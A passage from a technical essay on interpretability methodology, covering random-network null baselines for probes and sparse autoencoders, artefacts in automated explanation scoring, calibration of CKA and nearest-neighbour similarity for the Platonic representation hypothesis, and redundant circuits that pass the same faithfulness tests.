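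The essay allows for one reply, that the list could also include the correlations between features. This reply has since become stronger, because correlations in text are enough to produce a circle of months. The feature maps are no better as evidence, since features that occur together could form neighbourhoods for the same reason. The number helix supports the essay more firmly, because researchers showed that it affects the model's answers. Apollo Research itself warns that a powerful enough method can find structure that the model cannot use.

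### A fractal predicted by theory

In the cases so far, researchers saw a shape and then tried to explain it. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), as Engels and colleagues describe it, Shai and colleagues first predicted that a small transformer would represent its predictions in a fractal pattern, and then confirmed it. The training data came from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step.

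An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. The probabilities add up to one, so with three states they correspond to a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For some processes, the points that the observer can reach form a fractal. Representing the point takes two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues count this as a clear case of a multidimensional feature, although only in a toy setting.

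The theory predicts a point for every sequence of tokens, so researchers have little freedom to choose a shape that suits the results afterwards. They still have to find the triangle in the activations, for example by fitting a linear map to the predicted points. Testing the map on new sequences would guard against overfitting. Refitting it after shuffling the predicted points among the sequences would show whether the map is flexible enough to produce the fractal from any activations.

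Neither control would exclude a network that simply remembers recent tokens. Suppose each of three tokens moves the point halfway towards its own corner of the triangle. The point's position is then

½ × (corner of the last token) + ¼ × (corner of the one before) + ⅛ × (corner of the one before that) + …

and the points form a well-known fractal, the Sierpinski triangle. The last five tokens fix the position to within 1/32 of the triangle's width. A linear map could therefore draw the fractal from any activations that keep those tokens and their order in a linearly readable form, even if the network had learned nothing about hidden states. Bayesian updates are usually more complicated than this, so the informative result is how much better the trained network fits than a record of recent tokens.

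A demanding null would be to apply the same linear fit to that record and to the same network with random weights. A stronger one would be to train a second network on a different process that uses the same tokens. If the geometry reflects what each network has learned, each network's activations should match the points predicted for its own process better than the other network's activations do.

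## Probes and sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

The activations of a network with random weights still contain some information about its input tokens. Probes and SAEs can find this information, so a result that looks like evidence of learning may instead come from the text or from the probe or SAE itself.

### What an untrained network keeps

Before training, a language model's token embeddings are random, but every occurrence of "awful" gets the same one. Each layer adds an update to this vector instead of replacing it, so the original stays partly readable even when the updates are random. A linear probe can learn that the direction for "awful" goes with bad reviews, although the network carries no information about sentiment beyond which words appeared.

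The average of a sentence's token vectors still contains information about which words were in the sentence. Suppose a sentence has 30 different tokens, including "awful", each with a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's activations. If we project the average onto the vector for "awful", that word contributes 1/30 and the other 29 tokens add noise of about √(29/768)/30, so the signal is about five times the noise.

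A probe can also reach high accuracy by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. High accuracy is then poor evidence about how the network organises information.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this. Their main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. The labels have no grammatical content, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

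selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large non-linear probe were almost equally accurate on grammar, but the non-linear probe could memorise random labels nearly as well as it learned grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did not help on this task.

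Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives 65.2% accuracy on random labels for the second layer, compared with 71.2% for the first. Both layers were tested with the same type of probe, so accuracy on random labels must also depend on how easily a probe can recognise words in a given layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. Its method scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

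*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help. A probe that needs a lot of data or complexity scores worse, and the method does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

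Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes. Researchers can also design one to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using only their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) is higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

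### Three tests against 100 random networks

A control task keeps the network and scrambles the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomises the network instead, in three experiments that each use a Monte Carlo p-value to compare a trained network with 100 randomised ones.

The first experiment used linear probes to predict from BERT's averaged activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, though the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers. The experiment gives no evidence that BERT learned sentiment, but it doesn't rule it out, because each probe fit 768 weights to 900 sentences and the resulting noise in its accuracy could have hidden a modest effect.

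The second experiment was to predict the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences. This time only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, since much of that information is available from the token's identity and survives the random layers. The comparison is meant to measure how much the trained network adds.

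The third experiment, on the locations of places, tested part of a prominent claim about what language models know.

### The map of the world

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token. On places the probes had not seen, R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.88 for the 7B model and 0.91 for the 70B model. A non-linear probe on the 70B model did only slightly better, at 0.93. Probes also predicted the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have linear representations of space and time, which they regard as basic ingredients of a world model.

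They also noted that the map could be in the probe instead of the model. Suppose the model represents only which country a city is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could weight each direction by that country's coordinates, which would place every city at the centre of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each city as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the city's true location than the city's own predicted location was. Guessing would give 0.5. In the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had not seen the country. The probe put places in the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because a hierarchy of regional features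 could have the same effect. For the dates of historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

The random-network experiment repeated the place test on Pythia-160M, a model more than 400 times smaller than the largest Llama 2. It kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks that process them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last layer of the randomised network. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores (Z ≈ 25).

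Chance can't explain that difference, but it could still be small. If the null scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, a Z of 25 would mean a gain of 0.10 in R².

The 0.45 is not a direct baseline for the original study either. About a quarter of the world place names included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote such names as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not reveal the location. The Pythia experiment averaged the activations over all the tokens in a name, including "Iowa", which probably makes the embeddings appear to contain more geographic information than they would at the last token.

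Even without state names, words contain clues about location. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined which words lie close to the names of eastern and western places in word vectors that don't change with context. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and western ones to names such as "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many such associations to estimate longitude, which fits the earlier argument by Karkada's group that word co-occurrence makes coordinates readable.

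Probes can read coordinates from Llama 2, but this is weaker evidence for a world model than it first appeared, because some of that information is already in the word vectors. Training the blocks does add something, since R² in the Llama models climbed through the first half of the layers and was higher in larger models. A random-block test on Llama 2 70B would measure how much the blocks contribute to its R² of 0.91.

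Gurnee and Tegmark give better evidence that a model uses such information by intervening on a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracked release dates. Forcing the neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. The result covers one neuron and three examples, and they say they have not shown a causal world model.

Later work has looked for more detailed shapes in the same data. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits flexible functions of release date to Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 works, and tests them on a held-out half of the works, which guards against overfitting. Only a comparison with random blocks would show how much of the shape comes from the words in the works' titles.

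### How researchers score SAE features

An SAE can have tens of thousands of dictionary entries, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore use automated interpretation. One language model reads the passages on which an entry fires most strongly and writes a short explanation. Another model gets the explanation and some test passages, and tries to predict where the entry fires. There are three common versions of the test:

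- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the entry fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- **Detection:** the scorer judges whether the entry fires anywhere in a passage.
- **Fuzzing:** the pipeline marks some tokens in a passage, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation.

Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores for SAEs trained on random Pythia networks were close to those for the trained network, and the scores were closest in the larger models. In Pythia-70M, SAEs trained on the random networks scored relatively low.

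For example, one SAE feature from an untrained network fired on "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. Another, from a network with every weight randomised, fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A feature tied to one token is easy to explain accurately, so its explanation gets a high score.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an SAE might find such entries. The first is that random weights may preserve sparse structure already in the data. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long, mostly zero list of which features are present, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still recover z. The second is that random networks may create sparse structure. When the researchers passed unstructured noise through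 a small random network, an SAE needed fewer active entries to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the noise. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and makes parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which entries are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each entry adds to the reconstruction. The frozen-decoder baseline fixes these directions at random values and trains the rest of the SAE. The frozen-encoder baseline makes each entry respond to a fixed random direction and trains only the entry's threshold and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder baseline trains the decoder but keeps each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

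The table compares them with a fully trained SAE of the same type, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing rows give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five most relevant entries. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing entries can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
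|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing, one entry | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five entries | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. It relies on the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline is close on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three training runs per setting. But the baselines come much closer than we should expect if these scores measured only learned features.

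The soft-frozen decoder, which has the best explanation and editing results, is also less random than it sounds. Each entry must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each entry has a lot of room to learn. The researchers calculate that an entry has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but an entry could be useful well below that. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-entry probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637.

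The fully frozen versions are cleaner baselines, and selection partly explains their probing results. The probing test picks whichever of the SAE's 73,728 entries best separates the examples. Among that many random directions, the best match to a given concept has a cosine of about 0.09, more than four times the typical value. The editing test also involves selection, because it trains a mask to choose which entries to change. A useful combination of entries can then score well even if no single entry is meaningful.

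The same paper tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

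### Scoring an explanation without reading it

The test passages can also inflate explanation scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features. The passages on which a feature fired were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and false examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

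The site does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in the false examples were at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. A rule that counts the marks scored 0.969. It does not need their positions, because false examples have 3.6 marks on average and real ones have 1.9.

In OpenAI's 2023 release of neuron explanations, the cue is passage order, because the five passages that most activate each neuron come first. Predicting activity on those five gives a correlation of 0.227 with the real values, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this cue.

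Chen found no sign that the scorers relied on the middle-token cue, but only 16 examples per scorer could have revealed it, and it is still unclear whether they used the number of marks. To test whether explanations matter without the position cue, Chen cut new passages at random offsets. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. Jev had scored 0.478 on the original passages, though these also differed in length and in the mix of examples. Jev ranked the features similarly on both sets of passages.

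These cues probably do not explain the results on random transformers. Heap and colleagues did use scoring code related to one of the pipelines with a mark cue, but features from their noise control scored near chance, and those features should have scored well if the scorer had relied on the marks.

### What a high score on a random network means

Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of how each entry's activation is distributed over different tokens. An entry that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. The average entropy rose with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. The noise control had high entropy but poor explanations. Only trained networks produced entries that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations.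 Entropy measures how varied the tokens are but not whether the entry is meaningful, so it is useful only together with the explanation score.

Earlier studies found clearer gaps between trained and random models in other settings. Karvonen and colleagues found considerably more meaningful structure with SAEs on trained chess models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because rare words often correspond to rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. Anthropic researchers also found in 2023 that explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

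A trained network's features can be meaningful even if a random network also scores well. The explanation of the "papers" entry is correct, and the random network does preserve that word. But meaningful and trivial entries can both pass the test. Suppose 80% of meaningful entries pass and so do 75% of trivial ones. Passing would then multiply the odds that an entry is meaningful by 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, which would raise a 50% probability only to about 52%.

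Other evidence can still support the interpretation of a feature, such as Anthropic's experiment of turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A network with random weights can't serve as the null here, because it produces no sensible answers to change. A better null comes from adding random directions of the same length to the same trained model's activations and counting how often its answers drift towards any one subject.

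## Similarity scores between models

Researchers who doubt that a structure in one network is real can look for it in others. If networks trained on different data arrange the same inputs in the same way, the arrangement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Researchers need a similarity score to make this comparison, but the usual scores can be high even for networks that have nothing in common.

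### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and under this hypothesis a model that learns enough from either will represent the same underlying world.

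One argument for this is that each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that performs many tasks. Huh and colleagues also analysed an idealised learner. Whether it learns from images or text, the similarity it assigns to two events depends only on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. This is close to the statistic that produces the circle of months.

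In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. The researchers did not expect a perfect match, since the word "apple" does not tell a reader whether the fruit is red or green.

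### Global and local scores

Two models usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers compare the relations among inputs instead of the activations themselves. Let X hold one model's activations, with one row per input, and let Y hold the other model's activations for the same inputs in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

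where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. It is a global score because every pair of inputs contributes to it.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) is local. For each input, we list the k closest other inputs in each model, and then average the share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

mKNN = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

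Here is an example with four inputs and models that have only one dimension each. With one dimension, CKA is simply the squared correlation.

| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | CKA with A | mKNN with A (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 8²/(10 × 10) = 0.64 | 4/4 = 1 |
| C | −6 | −1 | 1 | 6 | 26²/(10 × 74) = 0.91 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

In A and B, the two animals are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two vehicles. In C, the dog and the car are closest to each other. mKNN therefore ranks B as more similar to A, while CKA ranks C as more similar.

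The hypothesis concerns the whole pattern of similarities, but Huh and colleagues measured convergence mainly with mKNN.

### How unrelated models get high scores

Suppose X and Y are independent noise with n inputs and d dimensions each, and every dimension has variance 1. CKA is still well above zero, for the following reasons:

1. The covariance between a dimension of X and a dimension of Y is zero in theory, but in a sample of n inputs it typically misses zero by about 1/√(n − 1).
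2. CKA squares these errors, so they can't cancel. There are d² of them, and Gröger and colleagues prove that they add up to d²/(n − 1) on average.
3. Dividing by the two terms in the denominator leaves a CKA of roughly d/(n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, the score for unrelated noise rises with the number of dimensions, from about 0.11 in 128 dimensions to 0.50 in 1,024 and 0.80 in 4,096. Using more inputs lowers the score.

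Width also inflates the score of models that do have something in common. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, CKA approaches 1 no matter how weak the true similarity is. This happens because the vectors for different inputs are nearly perpendicular in a very wide model, so any two such models have almost the same table of similarities between inputs, with large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere.

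Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their chance scores are lower than those of noise, but these scores still rise with width. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within two families, using the same 1,024 pictures, and found that the threshold for beating chance correlated with total width at 0.88.

Width has no such effect on mKNN. If two lists of neighbours are unrelated, a neighbour on one list appears on the other with probability k/(n − 1), which is just under 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs.

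Depth affects both scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 2-layer models have 4 such pairs, and two 128-layer models have 16,384. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 would average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16,384 about four. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if the models aren't converging.

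### Calibration against shuffled pairs

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues proposed a correction that works for any score with a known maximum. It builds on their shuffling test, which here matches each picture with a random caption and repeats the search for the best pair of layers. With 500 shuffles, the critical value τ is the 476th smallest of the 501 scores, including the real one. The calibrated score is

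max((observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

so a score at the critical value becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1.

For example, suppose CKA rises from 0.60 for a small model to 0.70 for a large one, while τ rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The raw scores suggest convergence, but both calibrated scores are 0.33.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

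| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, a version with a chance level of zero (global) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, the fit after rotating one set of points onto the other (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours (local) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours (local) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The original evidence from mKNN survived almost unchanged. The growth of global similarity with capability mostly disappeared, although the correlation remained positive at 0.45. The 204 pairs share the same 12 language models, from only three families, so they provide much less evidence than 204 independent pairs would.

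All 204 pairs still score higher than their shuffled versions on both kinds of score, so the models do have some global similarity. This is a weak test, because two models would pass it if both merely separated photographs of people from maps.

A version of CKA that counts only close neighbours showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which is weaker than the Platonic one because representations with matching distances would also have matching neighbours. Comparisons of video and language models gave a similar result, but mKNN rose clearly with language-model capability only for the larger video models.

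### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA is global and depends on distances, while mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours. In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* tried to separate these two differences with a global score that doesn't compare distances. The score is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

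After the same calibration, all 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with capability. The study concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

It then tested distances by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|ln(distance in model 1 / distance in model 2)| / t)

after putting both models' distances on a common scale. A smaller t demands closer agreement. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1 and 0.39 for t = 0.1, but less than 0.0001 for t = 0.01.

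| Strictness t | Share of mKNN score left | Share of tree score left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because the weights can only lower them. The weaker growth of both scores with capability is more informative. At the strictest setting, t = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs beat chance on neighbours and 40.2% did on trees. This gap may have little to do with the difference between local and global structure, since the tree has 1,023 links to compare and the neighbour lists have 10,240 entries.

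Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the tree score is less global than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If the tree lacked one of these links, adding it would create a loop, and we could then remove the loop's other link at the same input. The removed link would be longer than the added one, so the new tree would be shorter than the original, which therefore could not have been a minimum spanning tree.

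In their data, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. This helps explain why the September study found a rank correlation of 0.968 between the tree score and mKNN. The remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs. There was no clear evidence that their overlap grew with model size (p = 0.23 for five BLOOMZ models). The models therefore share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but the tree score does not show that they are converging on it.

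### What the calibration subtracts

Shi and colleagues also questioned whether calibration had shown that global convergence is absent. They use an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling:

chance CKA = √(P₁ × P₂) / (n − 1)

P is the effective number of dimensions of each model's activations. It equals 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions, and is close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. With 1,024 inputs, the chance CKA between two layers is 0.05 if each has 50 effective dimensions, and 0.49 if each has 500.

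The chance level can therefore vary greatly between layers of the same model. When a researcher calibrates the maximum over layers, τ is close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if the best real match is in a different pair. Suppose a small model's best match scores 0.40 and its chance level is 0.10 in every layer. Its calibrated score is about 0.33. A larger model's best match scores 0.50, also at layers with a chance level of 0.10, but another pair of layers has a chance level of 0.35. The larger model's calibrated score is only about 0.23, although its best match exceeds its own chance level by more than the small model's does.

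Calibration still gives a valid test of whether two models are more similar than chance. The difficulty comes from comparing calibrated scores across models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues measured how the ranking by CKA followed the ranking by size within four families of language models, where 1 means that CKA always rises with size:

| Family | Models | Before calibration | After calibration |
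|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared models only at the middle layer or only at the last, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Three models will fall in perfect order by chance one time in six, so the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results are weak evidence by themselves.

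The two papers disagree about unbiased CKA, which ought to help settle the dispute because its chance level is zero in every layer. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its trend from 0.65 to −0.01, but in the four families above, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. Shi and colleagues checked that their code for this score matches the earlier code, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models, the preprocessing or how the trend was measured.

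Preprocessing can matter even more than calibration. Huh and colleagues clip the activations before scaling each one to length 1. With clipping, similarity at the middle layer rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. With scaling alone, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. This is one family at one depth, but it shows that the growth in shared neighbours, which survived calibration, can depend on whether the activations are clipped.

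### The number of inputs

An mKNN value means little without the number of inputs. The ten nearest neighbours among 256 pictures are the closest 4%, but among 16,384 pictures they are the closest 0.06%, which is a much finer test. Shi and colleagues cite *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, which found that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on large sets of inputs and concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

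Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement on 15 pairs of vision and language models. The median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. Chance overlap fell faster, so the first value is about 2.3 times chance and the second about 14 times. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly constant, and the results for 10 and 100 neighbours agreed to within 4%. At least part of the drop therefore occurs because a fixed number of neighbours is a smaller share of a larger set, which makes the comparison finer. Even so, two models that share fewer than one in ten close neighbours are far from having the same representation.

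### The predictions that failed

Shi and colleagues recorded many of their predictions before running the experiments, and they report both the failures and the successes. Their main test of the calibration argument used the Pythia family. They predicted that calibration would lower the CKA trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.034 (p = 0.32), so they did not run three follow-up tests that depended on this result.

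Their theory allows for this result, because CKA grew faster than its chance level in the Pythia models. They forecast thresholds from each model separately and used them with the uncalibrated scores to predict which of two models would rank higher after calibration. This gave a prediction in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 were correct. The result supports their account of where the threshold comes from, but it is less impressive than predicting the lost trend itself, because the predictions relied on the uncalibrated scores.

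Another failed prediction is more relevant to the criticism of Gröger and colleagues. Shi and colleagues predicted that the trend for LLaMA-1 would stay positive if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum. Instead it reversed from 0.68 to −0.88, so calibrating after taking the maximum can't be the only reason the trend disappears.

Two models could agree on neighbours but not on distances if they learned the same order of distances on scales stretched unevenly relative to each other. This happened in a simplified mathematical model of two networks with different training objectives, but not in real image networks. All 64 pairs of image networks disagreed even about neighbours, and correcting for an uneven scale removed a median of 15% of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, compared with 100% in the theory. In existing vision and language models, such a correction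 explained almost none of the mismatch.

### Shared statistics and shared reality

The three 2026 papers agree that vision and language models share more neighbours than chance would produce, but none finds that the models' exact distances match. The papers differ on whether similarity beyond local neighbourhoods grows as models improve.

Even a clear answer wouldn't show what the models have in common. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models learn the same statistics of their data, from a stronger one, in which they recover the structure of reality. It suggests that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. Chance matches between pictures and captions can't explain the results, because shuffled captions would produce them too. But shuffling also destroys every regularity the pictures and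 captions share, including broad topics, so it can't distinguish a detailed model of the world from a rough sorting by subject. A stricter null would shuffle captions only among pictures of the same subject, such as birds or bridges, to test whether the models still agree.

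## Several circuits for one behaviour

Two networks can place the same inputs close together but compute with them differently. To find out how a network produces an answer, researchers look for a circuit and test it by changing the network's activations instead of only recording them. These interventions rule out many of the coincidences that affect probes and plots, but several incompatible circuits can still pass the same test.

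### How researchers find and score a circuit

In a language model, the components of a circuit are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An edge carries the output of one component to a later one. A circuit keeps some edges and cuts the rest.

The component at the end of a cut edge still needs an input. Zero ablation supplies zeros, while patching supplies the value the edge has when the model runs on an altered prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a model should complete with 73 or higher. The altered prompt replaces 1973 with 1901. Values from that prompt still carry information about wars and years, but they no longer rule out an end year before 1973.

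To decide which edges to keep, researchers patch one edge at a time and compute

importance = score with the edge patched − score in the normal run

where the score measures how strongly the model prefers a correct answer. They average this over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. At two runs per edge and prompt, the exact calculation for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 100 prompts takes about 6.5 million runs. Most researchers therefore use an approximation, such as multiplying the change in an edge's value by how sensitive the score is to small changes there.

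To test a circuit, researchers run it alone, with all other edges patched or ablated, and compare it with the full model. The circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model. One measure of faithfulness is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which their answers differ.

### Two pathways that each suffice

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism, as in the earlier example of a network with two pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through that example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B. Philosophers call this kind of redundancy overdetermination.

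There are four possible circuits, and any node outside the circuit is set to 0. The table shows their outputs.

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the network perfectly on normal inputs: "A only", "B only", and the circuit with both nodes. The first two tie for smallest, and no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them, because swapping the nodes leaves the network unchanged. Forcing each node to 1 in turn while X is 0 decides among the three circuits, because only the one with both nodes predicts both results.

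Importance scores can also mislead here. If X is 1 and we patch A with its value for X = 0, B keeps the output at 1, so A gets an importance of zero, and B does too when we patch it instead. A search that drops unimportant nodes would drop both and return the only circuit that fails. If we start from X = 0 and patch in a value from X = 1, either node switches the output on alone, so both look fully responsible.

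Researchers have removed seemingly important components from large models and seen others compensate, which they call the hydra effect. We know which interventions separate the candidate circuits in the small network, but in a large one the backup pathways may work only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

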